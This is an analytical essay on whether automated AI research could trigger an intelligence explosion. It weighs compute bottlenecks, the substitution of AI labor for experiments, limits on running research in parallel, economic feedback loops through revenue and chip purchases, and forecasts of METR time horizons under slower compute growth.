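Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought analysis of compute bottlenecks, argues that AI researchers could get much more out of a fixed supply of compute. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, design each one to answer more questions, and choose better ideas to test. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites work in which language models were sometimes more accurate than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

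Running smaller experiments offers the largest possible savings in compute. With the compute of one frontier training run, a laboratory can run one full-size test or 1,000 tests at a thousandth of the size. If the small tests are equally informative, it learns 1,000 times as much. But this gain happens only once, so to keep accelerating with the same chips, researchers would have to learn from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a frontier run's compute. Barnett's figures suggest that the fraction has been falling, but not that it could fall indefinitely.

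Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment takes. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute for experiments, and training a test model to a given ability takes 10. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, each test takes 5 units and the laboratory can run 20 tests instead of 10. Both inputs to research, labor and experiments, would then grow without any new chips.

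The objection is that the laboratory also uses the better algorithms in its frontier model. If that model becomes more capable but still takes 10 units to train, each full-size test also takes 10 units, and the laboratory can still run only 10 of them. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the number of such tests the world could run fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips.

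This is his best evidence, but it covers all the chips in the world. Frontier companies have acquired a growing share of those chips, so the number of near-frontier tests at these companies may not have fallen. Their compute for experiments certainly grew throughout.

Davidson adds that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, while automation might multiply research labor by thousands. Estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to find production methods suited to their new mix of inputs. AI researchers that think quickly might adapt in days or weeks.

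Factory estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers rather than better ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how fast AI progress would be if every researcher in a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. If that is right, and the laboratory has no extra compute, the ceiling must be above 6, and 6 is already slightly higher than the ceiling implied by the manufacturing estimate.

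Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that limited compute holds back the later stages of an explosion but not the early ones. His estimate rests mostly on his judgment of what excellent researchers could do, and he accepts that a skeptic could believe in a lower ceiling. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10 to 40 percent. Ho later put the chance of a similar event at 15 percent.

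### Lower returns when experiment compute stops growing

A fixed supply of chips can prevent acceleration even if the pace of research has no ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) shows this for the case where σ is exactly 1. If markets are competitive, the weight on compute then equals its share of research spending. OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, so compute's share was 59 percent. A broader calculation gives about 75 percent, and Ho and Whitfill use two thirds.

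If labor has a weight of one third, doubling it while compute stays fixed multiplies research effort by 2^(1/3), an increase of 26 percent. The return to research therefore falls to a third of its usual value. Ho and Whitfill had counted published papers to estimate returns between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Dividing by three lowers these to between 0.4 and 0.6.

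They also estimated the return for language models from OpenAI's own growth. Using continuous yearly rates of 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff, the calculation is

r = 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

A third of that is about 0.3. On any of these central estimates, progress on a fixed supply of chips would fade.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses the results from the paper counts without this correction. It calculates that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, and the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. If compute has a weight of two thirds and stays fixed, the same constants give 6.6, 9.6 and 13.9 months for the second, third and fourth doublings.

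Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller correction for the same problem. They lowered the return from 4 to 3, and their final estimate was 1.2. Cutting the return by two thirds at that step would have given about 0.5, and even the weight of 0.45 on compute in Ryan Greenblatt's rule would have given about 0.9. Their case for acceleration depends heavily on compute mattering less to research than companies' spending suggests.

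Spending shares may be misleading, however, since few companies sell AI chips and top researchers are scarce. Ho and Whitfill think that new statistical work on existing data would add little, and propose experiments instead:

- Give researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and compare how much each group improves an algorithm.
- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones.
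- Vary the training data and the algorithm separately, to see how much of software progress comes from data.

Patel and Han have since run an experiment of the third kind. The scaling test is the hardest to do properly, because checking whether a method works at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organizations outside the leading companies could afford.

An experiment with random compute budgets would show more about how well labor can substitute for compute if it also varied labor over a wide range. With equal weights, doubling labor alone makes research 1.33 times as fast if ρ is −1, 1.40 times if ρ is −0.2 and 1.41 times if ρ is 0. Few experiments could distinguish the last two. With 100 times the labor, research is 2, 6 and 10 times as fast, respectively. Researchers could hardly organize such a test with people, but they could with AI agents.

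### Dividing research among millions of AI workers

A company that automated its research could have a very large workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If an AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of expert research, that is enough for 20 million AI researchers. The paper gives a margin of error of a factor of ten in either direction.

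If those 20 million had shared the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute outside final training runs in 2024, each would have had $225 for a year of experiments. At $2 an hour, that pays for less than five days on one H100. If 3,000 people had shared the same budget, each would have had $1.5 million.

More chips would not remove every limit on such a workforce. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Suppose a project consists of ten experiments, each of which takes 30 days and builds on the one before, with 20 days of human thought and programming between them. The project takes 480 days. If AI reduces the time between experiments to nothing, the project still takes 300 days, however many researchers and chips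 the company has. Smaller models or faster chips could shorten the project by shortening each experiment.

Researchers also have to divide up the work and use each other's results. Two teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one, whereas a factory with twice the inputs can double its output by making more of the same product. Trammell calls the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at the same time "parallelization technology". In his model, the effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, this technology or the researchers.

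If the technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual conditions for an intelligence explosion still apply. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the algorithms improve, an explosion can still happen but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

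AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time improvement, after which finding better ways to coordinate would itself take research. Copies of one model also tend to share biases, so a million of them may produce far fewer than a million different ideas. Developers might eventually train more varied AI teams. Each AI researcher could also become more capable, which would speed up research without increasing the number that have to cooperate.

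Nobody has measured how quickly coordination improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, for a fixed period. The results would show at what size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools let larger groups work productively. Each added agent would need as much GPU time as the others, so that a shortage of compute isn't mistaken for a limit on coordination.

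## Whether better software brings more compute

Researchers hold the supply of chips fixed when they study whether software alone could set off an intelligence explosion, but real companies can buy more chips. A company whose AI finds a better training method can sell a better model, then use the revenue and new investment to rent more chips and train a larger one. If scale has driven most past progress, helping companies pay for more of it may be one of the most valuable effects of better software.

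### How one company turns better models into chips

Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025. In the first three months of 2026, its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion while demand surged for models that write code and work as agents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its compute spending rose with revenue, from $433 million in all of 2023 to around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic was reportedly on course to spend $6 billion in the second quarter, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion.

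Anthropic got some of its new capacity from a rival, xAI. By May 2026 it had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of xAI's Colossus 2 data center and all of Colossus 1, whose chips are equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Colossus 1 was already built, so Anthropic didn't have to wait for construction, but the deal didn't add to the world's supply of chips.

Software that makes models cheaper to run could also reduce the demand for chips. If each answer takes half as much compute and customers want 50 percent more answers, a company needs a quarter fewer chips. If customers want three times as many answers, it needs 50 percent more chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that usage was growing faster than costs were falling. This is the Jevons paradox, in which total use of a resource rises as it becomes cheaper to use.

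### Room to grow within the world's supply

A company with a small share of the world's chips can grow much faster than the chip industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold. If the two companies started with 20 percent and both grew at OpenAI's rate, they would double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five. World compute has since grown more slowly, by 2.6-fold in a year. If that slower growth continued, they would reach 80 percent in a little over three years.

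From then on, they could grow only about as fast as the industry. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. If better AI were already making the world's compute grow faster and faster, the growth rate should have risen. The comparison with 2023 is a little unfair, because ChatGPT had just set off a rush to buy chips. Still, growth has not returned to its earlier rate, even though revenue at the leading companies has soared.

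To keep compute growing fourfold a year without taking chips from others, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even though chips deliver about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year. Spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Three doublings would take it to almost 8 percent of today's output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

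### A model of the whole economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which that could happen. Some sectors produce goods and services, while others do research on software, chips and other technology. In each sector, AI takes over some of the tasks people used to do.

Automation then starts two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better chips run more AI researchers, who improve both software and the next chips. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more computing and research. Both loops have to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If they do, growth becomes explosive, meaning that it keeps accelerating and, in the mathematics, reaches infinity at a definite date.

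Whether this happens depends on labor's share of the economy, how quickly research gets harder in each technology, and how many tasks AI has automated. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough, and that automating 8 percent would double the economy's steady growth rate. Automating tasks in chip research matters about ten times as much as automating tasks in final goods production, because hardware research has run into diminishing returns more slowly.

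The low threshold depends on the model's formula for combining tasks, in which abundant AI labor can always partly make up for scarce human labor. If labor is the only input, AI does 13 percent of the tasks, and the amount of AI labor increases a millionfold, output rises about sixfold under this formula. If production instead needs every task in fixed proportions, output rises by at most 15 percent, because the only gain comes from people moving from the automated tasks to the others. Davidson and colleagues regard such bottlenecks as important but show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

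In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years, but the simulation leaves out the bottlenecks. An economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach infinite output.

### Two loops that are too weak alone

Cunningham and colleagues work out the condition for a simpler economy with one kind of AI capability. In words, acceleration sustains itself if

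software loop + extra training compute and data + extra research compute > 1

and in symbols

ac/(1 − φ) + y(t + d) + ay(x + k)/(1 − φ) > 1

Every symbol is an elasticity.

| Symbol | What changes | What rises by 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| a | Capability | Algorithmic efficiency |
| t and d | Capability | Training compute (t) or data (d) |
| y | Output | Capability |
| c | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Capability |
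| x and k | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Experiment compute (x) or compute for running AI researchers (k) |
| φ | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Algorithmic efficiency |

Only the software loop can run on a fixed supply of chips. The other two terms include y because both depend on output to pay for compute or data. The condition assumes that investment rises in proportion to output. It also assumes that φ is below 1, so algorithms don't accelerate without help from AI.

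Feedback loops that would each die out alone can sustain acceleration together, because their effects add up. In a made-up example, a 1 percent gain in capability leads to another 0.6 percent through better algorithms and another 0.5 percent through revenue and larger training runs. The combined 1.1 percent is larger than the original gain, though neither loop would produce that much alone.

| Further gain in capability | Software loop only | Economic loop only | Both |
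|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.60% | 0.50% | 1.10% |
| Round 2 | 0.36% | 0.25% | 1.21% |
| Round 3 | 0.22% | 0.13% | 1.33% |

The sum shows only whether the gains grow, because a round through the economic loop takes much longer than a round of software research.

Cunningham and colleagues did not put numbers on the economic terms, but their other figures allow a rough attempt. Their estimate for the software loop was about 0.56, which leaves 0.44 for the economic terms to supply. Take 6.5 for both a and t, as they do, with a return to research of 1. If compute has a weight of two thirds in research and data is left out, the requirement is

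y × 6.5 × (1 + 2/3) ≈ 0.44

so y has to be about 0.04. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise output by about 4 percent.

The required growth in output, 4 percent a point, is much easier to reach if output means one company's revenue rather than the whole world's production. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's revenue rose at least tenfold, or about 14 percent a point in logarithmic terms. Better models caused only part of this growth, since many customers were only just discovering what AI agents could do, but a third of it would be enough. For the world economy, growth of 4 percent a point would have nearly doubled output over the same 16 points. Investors can reduce the required growth for a while by spending a growing share of output on chips, as they are doing now.

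I therefore think one company could already be past the threshold while the world as a whole is far short of it. The company would stay past the threshold only as long as it could get more chips without driving up their price. By May 2026, GPU rental prices had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

### Better chips and data centers

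AI can also add compute by helping to design chips or making better use of existing ones. For example, the scheduling rule that Google got from AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Google had AI chips equivalent to about 4 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025. The same saving across all of them would be worth 28,000 H100s. That is a lot of hardware for one change to a program, but Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, so the saving equals little more than a day's shipments.

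New chip designs can do more. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure for agents also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Most of this is only weak evidence of AI's own contribution to chip design, but it matters for research because a shortage of experiments becomes more likely to hold research back if the capacity to run AI researchers keeps growing faster than the capacity to train test models.

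### Limits and delays

Money limits how much compute companies can add, though it may not be the next limit they reach. A one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Reaching 12 would take nearly $400 billion, most of which its cloud partners would have to pay up front. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then need to borrow, draw on savings or sell shares to keep expanding. In August, after studying Anthropic's plans, Epoch AI still thought financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

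Memory made up 63 percent of the component costs of AI chips by May 2026, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. A memory shortage would therefore probably slow the training of larger models before it left a laboratory with too few agents to do its research.

AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Each new site needs a grid connection or its own power plant, and may face opposition from local residents. Chipmakers also need enough packaging capacity to join processors to their memory. More programming labor does little to speed up any of this.

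| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| An agent improves its own scaffold, as in the ELITE experiment | 5 hours |
| A developer trains a frontier model | About 100 days |
| A cloud company installs chips after delivery | About 3 months in early 2025, and weeks by the end of that year |
| Amazon and Google deliver the capacity Anthropic ordered in April 2026 | Several years |

Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026. But a company has to order chips and power well before it knows how good its next model will be. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the slower feedback loops may take five to 20 years to transform the world, compared with a few months for the fastest.

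### What happens if compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues forecast how a slowdown in compute would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete with a given reliability. In their model, more compute lengthens the horizon by allowing larger training runs and more experiments to improve algorithms. If training compute and experiment compute both grow half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

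Slower compute growth delays harder tasks by more. Suppose the horizon is eight hours and doubles every seven months. It would reach a 40-hour week after 16 months and a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, after 31 months. If compute grew half as fast, it would take 33 and 61 months to reach them.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. It predicts that models will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would if past trends continued. They would complete those tasks 80 percent of the time seven years later than on the past trend. This delay is longer because the tasks that models can complete with 80 percent reliability are shorter, so more of the growth in task length has to happen after the slowdown.

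The delays could be longer, because extra compute seemed to lengthen the horizon by less at larger scales across the Llama and Qwen models studied. Allowing for this increases the estimated delay in reaching week-long tasks from two years to seven.

Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. If a stock of chips has just grown 2.6-fold in a year, and annual spending then stays flat while chips improve by 30 percent a year and none wear out, the stock still grows 1.8-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second. If a leading company's compute grew 1.6-fold a year, the model of Whitfill and colleagues implies that the horizon would double roughly every 20 months.

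All these forecasts assume that algorithms improve only as fast as experiment compute allows, so extra researchers, human or AI, make no difference. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and tested a version in which staff also matter. In that version, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. But the staff in that version are people, whose numbers at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year, while automation could multiply research labor by hundreds within months. If that labor could improve algorithms without many more experiments, AI would reach these milestones sooner than the model predicts, even with slower compute growth.
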